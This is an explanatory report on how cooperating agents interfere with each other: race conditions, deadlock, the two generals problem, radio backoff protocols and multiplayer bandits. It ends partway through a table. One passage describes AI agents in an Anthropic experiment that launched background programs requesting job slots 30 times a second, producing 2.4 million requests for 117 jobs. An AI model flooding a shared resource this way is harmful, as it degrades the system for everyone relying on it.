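# Resource contention and race conditions between cooperating agents that cannot communicate reliably

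## How agents with one goal get in each other's way

People, animals, machines or computer programs that share a job can spoil it without disagreeing about anything. Two colleagues may answer the same customer, or two programs may save to the same file and lose half the changes. Computer scientists study such failures under the heading of concurrency, which means that several activities overlap in time, and they call anything that takes in information and acts on it an agent. The agents in this report all want the same outcome and would accept any division of the work that achieves it, but they have no reliable way to tell each other which division to follow.

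Joseph Halpern, in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, treats agents with a shared goal as one team with identical utilities (they rank every outcome the same way) playing against "nature", which controls whether their messages get through. The agents don't have to bargain or fear a double-cross, but the problem is still quite difficult.

Much of this interference starts with resource contention, which occurs when two or more agents need something that cannot serve them all at once, such as a ladder, a radio frequency or a computer's memory. The AI company Anthropic had this problem with teams of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks by themselves. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a single shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processor time at about 100 agents, and staff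 had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs. For a team of 1,000, they gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

Contention does little damage if the agents queue, but it gets bad when their reaction to a shortage makes the shortage worse. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. Having no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Each agent was pushing its own jobs, so this is a borderline case of a common goal, but retrying sooner is just as natural for an agent that wants the whole queue served.

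### Wasted work, wrong results and standstill

Suppose Ana and Ben look after the pumps of a town's waterworks. Pump 3 fails, both see the warning light, and both drive out to fix it. This is duplicated effort, which is work spent on a task that another agent is doing or has already done. Nobody may notice the duplication, because the pump ends up running. But one repairer has wasted an afternoon, and any work that pump 5 needed in that time has not been done. If ten repairers respond to the same warning light, nine of the trips are wasted.

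Agents can also produce a wrong result. The depot's computer lists 10 spare valves, and Ana and Ben each bring one back. Ana reads 10 and works out that the new count is 11. Before she enters it, Ben also reads 10 and works out the same count. Both enter 11, but the shelf holds 12. This is a race condition, which means that the result depends on the order in which agents act, and some orders give a wrong result. Each person reads and then writes, so the four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one person finishes before the other begins, and the final count is 12. In the other four, both read before either writes, and the final count is 11.

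In this example, the agent that writes second is acting on a stale read, which is information that another agent has since changed. It overwrites the first agent's change, which is called a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on AI agents that share notes, gives a test that a computer can use to detect such races. A race has occurred if two agents read the same version of an item and both save changes that assume this version is still current, without the later one reading the item again. The test doesn't check whether the final text makes sense.

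A race of this kind took down part of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, on the night of October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it happened. Three copies of one program, run in case one failed, each kept a directory of network addresses current by applying the newest available plan. Before starting on a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. That night one copy ran unusually slowly. While it worked through its list, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then wrote its old plan over the new one, because its check had been correct when made but was now out of date. Although every copy had followed its rule, the clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now live, and with it every address for the main database service in the region. The programs could not repair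 the damage, and engineers needed more than two and a half hours to restore the directory.

Agents can also block each other, which stops work without causing any other error. In a deadlock, each agent holds something another needs while waiting for something another holds. For example, Ana has the ladder and waits for the drill, while Ben has the drill and waits for the ladder. The textbook case is the dining philosophers, a puzzle about diners who share forks. In a livelock, the agents keep reacting to each other but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside to the same side. Edsger Dijkstra addressed this in 1965 in *Solution of a problem in concurrent programming control*, which set out what computers sharing a resource must achieve. He ruled out any scheme that permitted "After you"-"After you" blocking, even if it was improbable. Rules that rely on chance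 generally fail this strict standard, since a run of bad luck has no fixed maximum length.

A later stage of the AWS outage came close to livelock. Once the directory worked again, the program that manages the physical servers had to re-establish a lease, a reservation that expires after a set time, with each of them. There were so many servers that leases timed out before the program could finish, and each timeout added work to the queue, so the program stayed busy without making progress. At 4:14 in the morning engineers cut the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 the leases were in place. Strictly, the program was delayed by its own backlog and not by another agent.

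The remaining version is starvation, in which the group makes progress but one agent never gets its turn. If Ana and Ben keep passing the only van back and forth, a third repairer never leaves the depot. For agents with a common goal, the problem is that the third repairer's pump stays broken, rather than the unfairness that would matter between rivals.

Fixing one of these problems can easily cause another. If Ana reserves the valve count while she updates it, the total comes out right, but Ben may have to wait for her to release it.

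### No messages, lost messages, late messages

How much agents can do about these problems depends on what they can tell each other. An agent with no communication channel has only what it knew at the start and what it can see, but that may be enough. For example, Ben can drive past pump 3, see Ana's van and carry on to pump 5.

An unreliable channel may lose or delay messages without the sender knowing. When messages are lost, the main difficulty is interpreting silence. If Ana radios Ben "I'll take pump 3" and hears nothing, he may not have received the message, or his reply may have been lost. He may also be slow or out of action, and telling those two apart is a separate hard problem.

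Delay can cause problems even when every message arrives. In *Position*, a paper on teams of AI agents, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example they call stale correction. Agent A sends everyone a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. A late message can be worse than a lost one, since an agent with no information may be cautious, while an agent with outdated information has something definite but false to act on. Agents that reason slowly are more exposed to this problem. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model may reason for seconds or minutes about an action that takes milliseconds, and the world can change several times during that time.

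### The two generals

No number of confirmations can make up for an unreliable channel if the agents need certainty. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the argument in 1975, using two groups of gangsters as the example, and the database researcher Jim Gray recast it with generals in 1978.

Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but the enemy will destroy a division that attacks alone. The generals have not yet agreed on a plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), the generals still cannot attack even though the messenger happens to get through every time that night.

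General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. So A acknowledges the acknowledgement, but again does not know whether its message arrived. To prove that no other exchange of messages avoids this problem, suppose that some plan does work.

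1. Among all the ways the night could go in which both generals attack, pick one in which the fewest messages arrive. At least one must arrive, or B would never hear of the attack.
2. Look at the last message to arrive, and say that A sent it. A hears nothing afterwards, so the night looks the same to A whether or not that message got through. A attacks either way.
3. Now suppose the enemy captures that messenger, and any that B sends later. A still attacks. The plan promises that nobody attacks alone, so B must attack as well.
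4. Both have now attacked with one message fewer than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

If a plan relies on its last message, losing that message breaks the plan, and if it doesn't, the generals can drop the message and apply the same reasoning to the one before it. *Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication* (2021) states the result for deterministic protocols, which leave nothing to chance. Adding coin tosses doesn't provide certainty either, because fixing their outcomes in advance leaves a deterministic plan.

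Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of what the generals know. A guaranteed joint attack needs common knowledge, which means that both generals know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each successful crossing by a messenger adds only one level, so no finite number of crossings is enough. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that any correct protocol for this problem guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

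Agents cannot create common knowledge over an unreliable channel, but they can start with some. The generals' problem assumes that they start without a plan. If they had agreed a week earlier to attack at dawn on the first of the month, they would not need a messenger. Halpern and Moses note that members of a community can have common knowledge just by belonging to it, as all licensed drivers know what a red light means, and that computers can get it from information put into them before they join the system.

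### What a few spare copies buy

Most shared work does not need certainty. Suppose the generals also settle for less, and each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of not arriving.

| Plan | Both attack | One attacks alone | Neither attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sends one messenger and attacks regardless; B attacks if he arrives | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| B also sends a reply, and A attacks only if it arrives | 81% | 9% | 10% |
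| Ten messages go back and forth; each general attacks only after the last one due to him | 35% | 4% | 61% |
| A sends three messengers with the same message and attacks regardless; B attacks if any arrives | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

The acknowledgement hardly lowers the chance of a lone attack, and mostly shifts that risk from A to B. Longer exchanges do lower it, but mainly by making any attack unlikely, which reflects the theorem. Sending three copies works far better, because all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 1,000 times. With six copies, that falls to one in a million.

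These figures assume that each messenger's chance of being lost is independent of the others'. If the enemy holds the only pass, all three messengers fail, and sending the extra two doesn't help. Halpern's paper adds that in the situations the puzzle represents, it is often hard to say what the probability of loss is.

When an agent sends several copies of a message, the receiver may get it more than once. Repeating "attack at dawn" or "close valve 7" is harmless, but repeating "give valve 7 another quarter turn" is not. If an action is unsafe to repeat, the sender can give every copy of the message the same number, and the receiver can ignore any number it has already seen.

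Engineers often rely on at-least-once delivery, in which the sender repeats a request until an acknowledgement comes back. Mike Dahlin's lecture notes for a systems course at the University of Texas present it as a solvable problem related to the generals' problem, which has no solution. If one message in ten is lost in each direction, a single try ends without an acknowledgement 19% of the time, and three tries all fail this way about 0.7% of the time. But all three requests are lost only 0.1% of the time, so when the sender has heard nothing after three tries, the odds are about six to one that the other agent got the request. A sender that then gives up and does the job itself will usually duplicate the work.

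If Ana and Ben misunderstand each other, one of them makes a needless trip, which is wasteful but bearable. A misunderstanding is more serious in the two generals' problem, because the generals must attack at the same moment and a lone attack is a disaster.

### Why identical agents act alike

Unlike the generals, who need to do the same thing, Ana and Ben need to do different things. This creates a difficulty that would remain even if every message arrived.

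Halpern and Moses define a protocol as a deterministic function of an agent's history, which consists of what it knew at the start and everything it has sent and received since. If two agents have the same protocol and the same starting knowledge, their first actions are identical. As long as they also observe the same things, their histories continue to match, and so do their actions at every later step. Two such agents facing two broken pumps both go to the same pump. If their protocol is to turn back on seeing another agent, both turn back. A more sophisticated protocol does not prevent this if both agents use it.

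The agents need symmetry breaking, which means anything that makes them act differently when they are otherwise identical. Giving each robot a different number or starting place works, and so does chance. If each agent tosses a coin to choose between the two pumps, they separate on the first toss half the time, and the probability that ten tosses all fail to separate them is 1 in 1,024.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that this problem also affects real agents, even though they seldom have exactly the same information. In an early run of a game-building task, 30 agents built on the same language model came online at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the argument does not strictly apply to them, and the other 12 agents did choose something else. But there was evidently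 too little randomness to stop most of the agents from choosing the same name. In another experiment, each agent in a group was told to make something impressive, and over half chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Those agents could talk to each other, but a communication channel does not help agents that do not think to use it to make different choices.

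### Four families of rule

The rules that agents use to stay out of each other's way fall into four families.

- Random choice or waiting lets chance pick an agent's task or its moment to act, as in backoff, where an agent waits a random time after a collision (two agents picking the same resource at the same moment, so that at least one gains nothing) and usually waits longer after each further collision.
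- A convention is a rule fixed in advance that tells each agent what to do without further messages, such as "Ana takes the odd-numbered pumps".
- A claim marks a resource as taken before work on it starts, either with a lock, which stays until its holder removes it, or with a lease, which runs out by itself.
- Checking for conflicts afterwards, or optimistic concurrency control in the language of databases, means working without locks, looking at the end for anything that changed underneath, and redoing the work if something did.

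The choice between claims and later checks depends partly on whether waiting or lost work does more harm. Yang and colleagues observe that with language models, a lock can keep others waiting through a long stretch of reasoning, while a failed check discards reasoning already done. *CoAgent* (2026), which proposes a new scheme for AI agents, finds three approaches in current systems: running one agent at a time, which amounts to a claim on everything; dividing the files in advance so that no two agents write to the same ones, which is a convention; and giving each agent its own copy and merging the copies at the end, which is a check afterwards. The paper does not list random choice, the easiest way to break a symmetry, among these approaches.

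## Radio senders sharing channels

Random choice has been used longest in radio. Several senders share one frequency, and if two transmit at the same time, a receiver can't make out either message and both must be sent again. It doesn't matter which sender goes first, but they can't agree on an order over the radio because those messages would use the same channel and could collide too.

Computer scientists call the problem contention resolution. In *Contention Resolution, With and Without a Global Clock*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a general definition in which n parties each need a shared resource for one unit of time. In each time step, a party can either grab the resource or stay idle. A party that grabs it alone succeeds, but if two or more grab it in the same step, they all fail. This definition also fits programs sending requests to an overloaded server.

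### Slotted ALOHA

ALOHA was a radio network that the University of Hawaii started in 1968. Its slotted version divides time into slots, each long enough for one message. Every sender with a message waiting transmits in each slot with the same probability p. If n senders are waiting, the chance that a slot carries a message can be worked out in four steps.

1. A particular sender succeeds if it transmits, which has probability p, and the other n − 1 all stay silent, which has probability (1 − p)^(n−1).
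2. Any of the n senders could be the lucky one, and no two can succeed in the same slot, so the slot succeeds with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1).
3. The slope of this expression as p changes is n(1 − p)^(n−2)(1 − np). It is positive when p is below 1/n and negative when p is above, so the best choice is p = 1/n, or one transmission per slot on average.
4. At that choice the slot succeeds with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). This is 50% for two senders and about 39% for ten, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows.

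So a large group of senders wastes 63% of the slots even when they all follow the best version of this rule. The wasted slots are either silent or lost to collisions, and changing p reduces one kind of waste only by increasing the other.

To use p = 1/n, the senders must also know n, but they don't. The next table shows the results when ten senders all use the same wrong estimate of n.

| Number they believe are waiting | Slots with a success | Silent slots | Slots with a collision |
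| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 62.4% |
| 10 (correct) | 38.7% | 34.9% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 31.5% | 59.9% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 90.4% | 0.4% |

Underestimating the number of senders is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. Cai and colleagues note that if the senders make σ transmissions per slot on average, a slot succeeds with probability of roughly σe^(−σ). An underestimate leads to too many transmissions, which makes successes fall exponentially, whereas too few transmissions reduce successes only in proportion.

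This makes a fixed p dangerous. Suppose the senders always use p = 0.1 and a burst of traffic leaves 50 of them waiting. The success rate drops to 2.9%. If new messages arrive faster than that, the number of waiting senders grows, which lowers the success rate further, and the channel ends up close to livelock. *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2026) recounts the theoretical result that with any fixed p and any positive rate of new messages, only finitely many messages ever get through, even if the system runs forever. Knowing n would solve the problem. *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2022) notes that a large group of senders that always use 1/n can handle any total arrival rate below 1/e messages per slot.

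### Backoff in Ethernet and Wi-Fi

Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs avoided the need to know n when they designed Ethernet, a network in which computers share a cable much as ALOHA's senders shared a frequency. Under their rule, binary exponential backoff, a computer treats each collision as evidence that the channel is crowded. *Measured Capacity of an Ethernet* (Boggs, Mogul and Kent, 1988) describes the rule as an attempt to estimate how many computers are waiting. On the original Ethernet, a computer applies the rule as follows.

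1. It listens until the cable is quiet, then transmits.
2. If it detects a collision, it keeps transmitting just long enough for the others to notice too, then stops.
3. After the k-th collision of the same packet, it picks a whole number at random from 0 to 2^k − 1 and waits that many slots of 51.2 microseconds. The range stops growing at 0 to 1,023.
4. It goes back to listening. After a success it resets k to zero, and after 16 collisions it gives up and discards the packet.

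After two computers collide, each picks 0 or 1 at random, so they collide again half the time. If they do, they pick from four numbers, then from eight, so the chance that all three rounds fail to separate them is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1 in 64. If they picked from only two numbers each time, the chance would be 1 in 8. With a hundred computers, the early rounds are almost certain to fail, but each failure doubles the range until there are enough numbers for all of them.

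Wi-Fi cannot use step 2, because a radio's own transmission drowns out the other signals it would need to hear. A Wi-Fi station infers a collision when no acknowledgement comes back. The missing reply is ambiguous, as in the two generals problem, but here a wrong guess only means sending a packet twice. Stations also wait a random time after a successful transmission before sending again, so that they don't all start at once when the channel becomes free. *Is Collision-Free Backoff Worth It in Wi-Fi?* (2026) describes the procedure. A station sets a counter to a random number from 0 up to a limit, lowers it by one for every idle slot, freezes it while a neighbour transmits, and sends when it reaches zero. Each collision in a row roughly doubles the limit, for example from 15 to 31 and then 63, up to a maximum of 1,023.

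Freezing the counter can delay a sender more than doubling its limit does. In tests with commercial Wi-Fi equipment in an office, *BLADE* (2026) follows one packet through several collisions. Its limit rose from 15 to 31, which should have capped the wait at 279 microseconds, but the actual waits were 43.5 and 25.5 milliseconds because the counter kept freezing while other devices transmitted. The median wait across the tests was under a millisecond, but one in 10,000 exceeded 200 milliseconds, which is enough to disrupt a video call.

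Random draws keep the same stations from colliding forever, but also prevent them from settling into a rotation with no collisions. *Is Collision-Free Backoff Worth It in Wi-Fi?* compares ordinary backoff with schemes that try to reach such a rotation by using a deterministic wait after each successful transmission. Stations that have landed in different places in the cycle then stay there, in effect following a convention they reached by chance. But a station that runs out of data loses its place and must return with a random draw.

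### Which backoff rules are stable

Whether backoff keeps a channel usable in the long run depends heavily on the mathematical model. In Frank Kelly's model, the simplest, new messages arrive at random at an average rate of λ per slot, each with its own sender. No sender ever gives up, and any number of messages can be waiting. A backoff rule is stable at rate λ if the channel keeps clearing its entire backlog, in a finite time on average.

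Aldous (1987), in *Ultimate instability of exponential back-off protocol for acknowledgment-based transmission control*, proved that binary exponential backoff fails this test at every positive λ. Its success rate goes to zero in the long run.

Suppose first that no message gets through. A message that has collided k times then transmits in each slot with probability 2^(−k), so it stays at that stage for about 2^k slots. Messages enter each stage at a rate of λ per slot and, once the stage has filled up, leave it at the same rate. They leave by transmitting, so every full stage adds λ transmissions per slot. After t slots about log₂ t stages are full, and the total is about λ log₂ t transmissions per slot, which grows without limit. In the real process some messages do get through, which leaves fewer waiting to retransmit, but Aldous showed that there is still a positive chance that the number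 of transmissions per slot keeps growing like the logarithm of time.

Shorter backoff waits make things worse. With waits that grow like a power of k, only finitely many messages ever get through. Goldberg and Lapinskas showed in 2022 that much longer waits also fail, because a message that has a few early collisions waits so long that the average time in the system is infinite. Aldous conjectured that no backoff rule of this type is stable at any positive arrival rate, but for decades the best general result was much weaker. In *A Bound on the Capacity of Backoff and Acknowledgment-Based Protocols*, Goldberg, Jerrum and colleagues (2004) proved instability only for arrival rates of at least 0.42.

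The difficult cases were rules that mix long stretches of constant probability, as in ALOHA, with stretches of exponential backoff. Under some of them the channel repeatedly goes almost silent, because nearly all the waiting messages have reached the same long wait and are too few to make much noise. Aldous's argument fails here because it needs the noise to stay high. Goldberg and Lapinskas proved the whole conjecture in 2026. In the hardest case, they track how old waiting messages refill the emptied stages, and show that the backlog eventually overwhelms the channel. Their theorem covers rules in which the chance of transmitting depends only on the number of past collisions, and they leave open whether waiting times with some other distribution could do better.

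The results are different when a fixed number of stations N each keep their messages in a queue and transmit only the one at the front, so that at most N messages compete at once. For this model, Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff (1996) proved in *Analysis of backoff protocols for multiple access channels* that binary exponential backoff is unstable if the total arrival rate is above 1/2, the stations share it equally, and N is large enough. They also proved that quadratic backoff, in which waits grow like the square of the number of collisions, is stable for any total rate below 1 and any number of stations. Gentler backoff therefore does better with a fixed set of queues, although it does worse when new senders keep arriving. This is an argument for quadratic backoff in a fixed network, though a stable channel can still have long delays.

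The exact arrival rates at which exponential backoff is stable among queues are still unknown. According to the survey *Randomized Communication in Radio Networks* (2018), Al-Ammal, Goldberg and MacKenzie proved it stable for total arrival rates that shrink faster than N^(−0.75) as the number of stations, N, grows, which leaves a wide gap between the proven rates and 1/2.

Cai and colleagues propose a shared clock as the small piece of extra knowledge that would help senders most. In their model, an adversary decides when each of n senders wakes up, and the senders learn only whether their own attempts succeed. If each sender knows only how long it has been awake, then with high probability at least one must wait for a time of order at least n log n/(log log n)². A clock that everyone can read reduces this to n(log log n)^(1+o(1)), which is only slightly more than n. Every sender starts from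 the probabilities of exponential backoff and multiplies them by a factor determined by the binary digits of the current time. All the senders therefore raise or lower their probabilities together, and a factor that suits the number currently competing keeps recurring.

Earlier researchers had achieved waits proportional to n, or a constant share of useful slots, when senders could hear whether other senders' slots succeeded, knew n to within a constant factor, or all started at the same moment. Any one of these conditions is enough, and each gives the senders information they could otherwise have learned from a message.

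### Why Ethernet worked anyway

Despite these proofs, Ethernet became one of the most successful network technologies in history. According to Mogul and Kantarjiev's *Retrospective on "Measured Capacity of an Ethernet"* (2019), Ethernet's co-inventor Boggs kept on his office door a letter from a physicist who had proved that it could not work.

In 1988, Boggs and colleagues deliberately overloaded a 10-megabit Ethernet by having 24 computers produce packets faster than the cable could carry them. With packets of 1,536 bytes, the cable ran at about 97% efficiency, and each computer got a packet through every 31 milliseconds, compared with 30 without collisions. With the shortest packets, efficiency was still about 85%.

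Ethernet can reach 93% efficiency with large packets even when many computers compete to send, though a common belief at the time was that it saturates at 37% load. The 37% figure is the success rate of the slots in which computers compete, and these are short compared with the packets. A 1,536-byte packet takes 1,229 microseconds to send. A large crowd competing with the ideal probability needs about 2.7 slots to produce a winner, of which 1.7 are wasted. At 51.2 microseconds each, the wasted slots add only 88 microseconds per packet. The test cable was more efficient because it was shorter than the maximum, so collisions ended sooner. ALOHA's senders could not detect a collision and stop, so they lost a whole message each time.

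The instability theorems don't apply to Ethernet either, because it breaks their assumptions. It allows at most 1,024 computers, and they discard a packet after 16 collisions. Goldberg and Lapinskas point out that giving up after any fixed number of collisions makes every backoff rule stable. If 0.1 messages arrive per slot and each is tried at most 16 times, there are at most 1.6 attempts per slot in the long run. By the formula σe^(−σ), about 32% of slots would then succeed, which is about three times the 10% required to keep up with arrivals. Giving up does mean that a packet is occasionally lost, and other software has to notice and send it again.

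Real computers also hold back new data when the network is full, whereas the arrivals in Kelly's model never slow down. And most networks carried little traffic. Boggs and colleagues put typical loads well below 50%, and often nearer 5%.

The theorems are more relevant to cloud services. Goldberg and Lapinskas reported in 2022 that AWS and Google Drive advise customers to use exponential backoff when a server is busy. A public service also has no fixed set of stations with queues. Giving up after enough failures still works there. Even plain backoff would have greatly helped Anthropic's agents that requested a slot 30 times a second.

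Fairness was a weaker point. When three computers competed in the 1988 tests, one often lost to the other two several rounds in a row. Backoff alone causes this. Suppose A and B collide, A wins, and A has another packet ready. At the next collision, A counts one collision and picks a delay of 0 or 1, while B counts two and picks from 0 to 3. A goes first in five of the eight combinations, B goes first in one, and they tie in two. If B loses again, it picks from 0 to 7 at the next collision, and A goes first in 13 of 16 combinations. One computer can therefore send many packets in a row while another waits, a mild form of starvation that later researchers named the capture effect. Mogul and Kantarjiev concede that they probably saw it in 1988 but failed to understand it, and that their employer later had to redesign a network chip as a result.

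Wired Ethernet today avoids the problem by running each cable to a switch, which queues the packets. Wi-Fi devices still have to share radio channels.

### Several channels of unknown quality

With several channels, senders can avoid collisions by spreading out. But some channels may be better than others, and the senders don't know at first which. Researchers call this the cooperative multiplayer bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos, and they call the channels arms. In each of T rounds, each of m players picks one of K channels. A player who is alone on a channel receives a random reward whose average depends on the channel, and players who collide get nothing. The players try to maximize the group's total reward.

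*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) describes radio channels whose paying owners leave them idle part of the time. Other devices may use a channel while it is idle, but they have to find out which owners are usually quiet and avoid using the same channel at the same time as each other.

Regret measures how much the players lose by not knowing everything from the start. If the channels have average rewards μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_K, then

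regret = T(μ₁ + … + μ_m) − the total expected reward of the players' choices.

Suppose two players have three channels with averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The best they can do is 1.7 per round. If they settle on 0.9 and 0.3, they lose 0.5 per round, and if they both keep choosing the best channel, they lose all 1.7. If they never correct either mistake, their regret, which is the total loss over T rounds, grows in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round approaches zero. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, regret of order √T is 1,000, while T^(2/3) gives 10,000 and T^(3/4) about 32,000.

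### Musical Chairs

In 2016, Jonathan Rosenski, Ohad Shamir and Liran Szlak introduced a simple method called Musical Chairs for spreading players across channels. Once the players know which m channels are best, each picks one of them at random every round until it finds itself alone, then stays on that channel permanently. No two players can settle on the same channel, and no player needs to know which channels the others hold. This version assumes that players can detect their own collisions and know the gap Δ between the average rewards of the mth-best channel and the next best.

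Lugosi and Mehrabian removed both requirements, though their players have to know m and T. When players can't see collisions, a reward of zero could mean a bad channel or another player on the same channel, but a positive reward proves that the player was alone. All players follow the same procedure.

1. They pick channels uniformly at random and record the rewards. Each pick escapes collision with probability (1 − 1/K)^(m−1), so a player divides its average by this number to estimate the channel's true quality. With ten channels and three players the number is 0.81, and an observed average of 0.73 points to a true one of about 0.9.
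2. When a player sees a clear enough gap between its m-th and (m+1)-th best channels, it knows which m to use. It nevertheless goes on picking at random for 24 times as long as it has already played.
3. It then plays Musical Chairs on the best m channels until it gets a positive reward.
4. It stays on that channel until the end.

The second step keeps the correction in the first step accurate for the other players, though it looks wasteful. If a quick learner settled on a good channel early, that channel would look bad to players who were still measuring it. The players can't tell each other when they are done, so each waits long enough for the slowest to finish.

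The regret of this method is of order mK log(T)/Δ², which grows very slowly with time T. But it becomes very large when the gap Δ between channels is small, because the players need a long time to tell two nearly equal channels apart. When players can see collisions, a variant has regret of order K²m√(T log T), regardless of the gap.

### Collisions as messages

Players can send each other messages by colliding on purpose, since a collision spoils the other player's reward. Pacchiano, Bartlett and Jordan (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, use this to build a code for players who cannot see collisions. The players are numbered and begin by rotating through the channels, with player p starting on channel p, so they don't collide. When player 1 can separate the channels into a better and a worse group, it stops rotating and stays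 on the best channel for an agreed number of rounds. The others notice that a channel that used to give high rewards now gives low ones, and infer that a message is coming.

The message has one bit per channel. In each block of rounds, player 1 sends a 1 by occupying the best channel and a 0 by staying off it, and the others read the bit from their rewards when they visit that channel. All the players then know which group of channels is better, and they repeat the process within smaller sets. The collisions reduce the players' reward, but by less than the exploration they had to do anyway, and total regret still grows only as log T when the gaps between channels are clear.

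In *Coordination without communication*, Bubeck and Budzinski (2020) object that real devices may not be meant to communicate at all once the game has started. They ask whether two players, Alice and Bob, can share three channels without ever colliding.

Alice and Bob can collide for the rest of the game if they explore in turn and then Alice takes the best channel and Bob the second best. When channels 1 and 2 are equally good, Alice may rank channel 1 first while Bob ranks it second, so both stay on it. They can still collide if they agree to treat channels as equal when the measured difference is below some threshold, with Alice taking the lower number and Bob the higher. If the true difference is right at the threshold, one player may measure it as just above and the other as just below.

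Bubeck and Budzinski have the two players choose the threshold before the game, using random numbers that both can see. The threshold is then unlikely to be close to the true difference, whatever that difference is. This change reduces the plan's regret to order T^(4/5).

To do better, the players must handle small disagreements about how good the channels are. A disagreement is safe if only one of them would move as a result. Suppose the best two channels are 1 and 3, with Alice on 3 and Bob on 1. If 3 becomes the worst, Alice moves to 2. If 1 then becomes the worst, Bob moves to 3. If 2 becomes the worst after that, Alice moves to 1. The best two channels are 1 and 3 again, but Alice and Bob have changed places. Any complete plan therefore needs a border somewhere at which they swap, and a small disagreement there puts them on the same channel.

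The players solve this by swapping through the spare channel. If Alice is on 2 and Bob is on 1, Alice moves to 3, then Bob moves to 2, and then Alice moves to 1. They don't collide even if one player is a step ahead. Alice has to use a bad channel during the swap, so the players limit swaps to a narrow strip of possible measurements, which they place at random and shrink as their measurements improve. Over T rounds, they never collide with probability at least 1 − 1/T, and their expected regret is at most 2²⁰√(T log T). This bound grows at close to the best possible rate, but its constant is about a million, so it is uninformative until the game has lasted trillions of rounds.

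*Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) extended the result to any number of players and channels. The players' shared random numbers can come from a public source, such as unpredictable weather, as long as they don't affect the quality of the channels. Without shared random numbers, Bubeck and Budzinski could match the regret for two players and three channels only by letting the players collide on purpose.

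### A conjecture refuted

All these methods rely on each channel having a fixed average reward. In the harder, adversarial version, an opponent chooses all the rewards in advance and can vary them arbitrarily from round to round. The opponent represents a hostile environment, and the players still share one goal. Signalling by collision becomes much harder because the opponent can set a channel's reward to zero for any number of rounds, and a player using that channel cannot tell this from a collision.

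Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke found a method for m players with regret of order T^(1 − 1/(2m)), which is T^(3/4) for two players and T^(0.95) for ten. They conjectured that without visible collisions or shared random numbers, even two players could not beat T^(2/3). *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, October 2026) disproved this with a method whose regret is of order m^(3/2)√(KT) log²(KmT), so the exponent of T is 1/2 for any number of players. The paper is accompanied by a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

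The players send messages through a code in which a zero reward carries no information. In each signalling round, a public schedule specifies a set of the message's bits and whether an odd or an even number of ones among them means "join". The sender joins the receiver's channel or keeps off it, depending on those bits. If the receiver gets a positive reward, the sender must have kept off, so the receiver learns whether the number of ones is odd or even. After the receiver has learned enough of these facts, only one message fits them all.

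An opponent can delay this for any number of rounds by making rewards zero, but the players lose nothing in those rounds because there is no reward to miss. Gan shows that if g channels have a positive reward in some round, the players lose at most g by signalling instead of earning, and they learn something with probability at least g/(8mK). On average they therefore lose at most 8mK for each useful observation, however many rounds it takes.

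The messages also have to be rare. The conjecture was plausible because a single learner who is penalized for every change of channel can't beat T^(2/3), and here every change of plan also carries a penalty because it has to go through this code. Gan avoids this limit by having one player, the coordinator, do the exploring. The coordinator can try a new channel in every round without telling anyone, while the other players keep their channels for long stretches. The coordinator sends new assignments only about √(mT/K) times.

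A public table of random schedules replaces the shared random numbers. The coordinator privately picks a row and teaches the row's number to the others through their rewards. The opponent may know the whole table, but it must fix the rewards before the coordinator picks. If the opponent could watch and react, two players with three channels and no shared random numbers would have regret proportional to T, even if they could see their collisions.

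This method is impractical for real radios because the number of cells in its table grows roughly as T^(9/2), where T is the number of rounds. That is about 30 trillion cells for 1,000 rounds, before counting other factors. The proof still shows that being unable to exchange messages need not make the players' regret grow faster with time, provided they can prepare together beforehand.

The methods differ widely in how much the players prepare. In all of them, the players act in common rounds. They also know their number in advance, except in the 2016 version of Musical Chairs, where they estimate it from the collisions they see.

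| Method | Numbered players | Shared random numbers | Visible collisions | Rewards | Regret grows with T as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musical Chairs, 2016 version | No | No | Yes | Fixed averages, known gap | log T |
| Lugosi and Mehrabian | No | No | No | Fixed averages, clear gap | log T |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Fixed averages, clear gap | log T |
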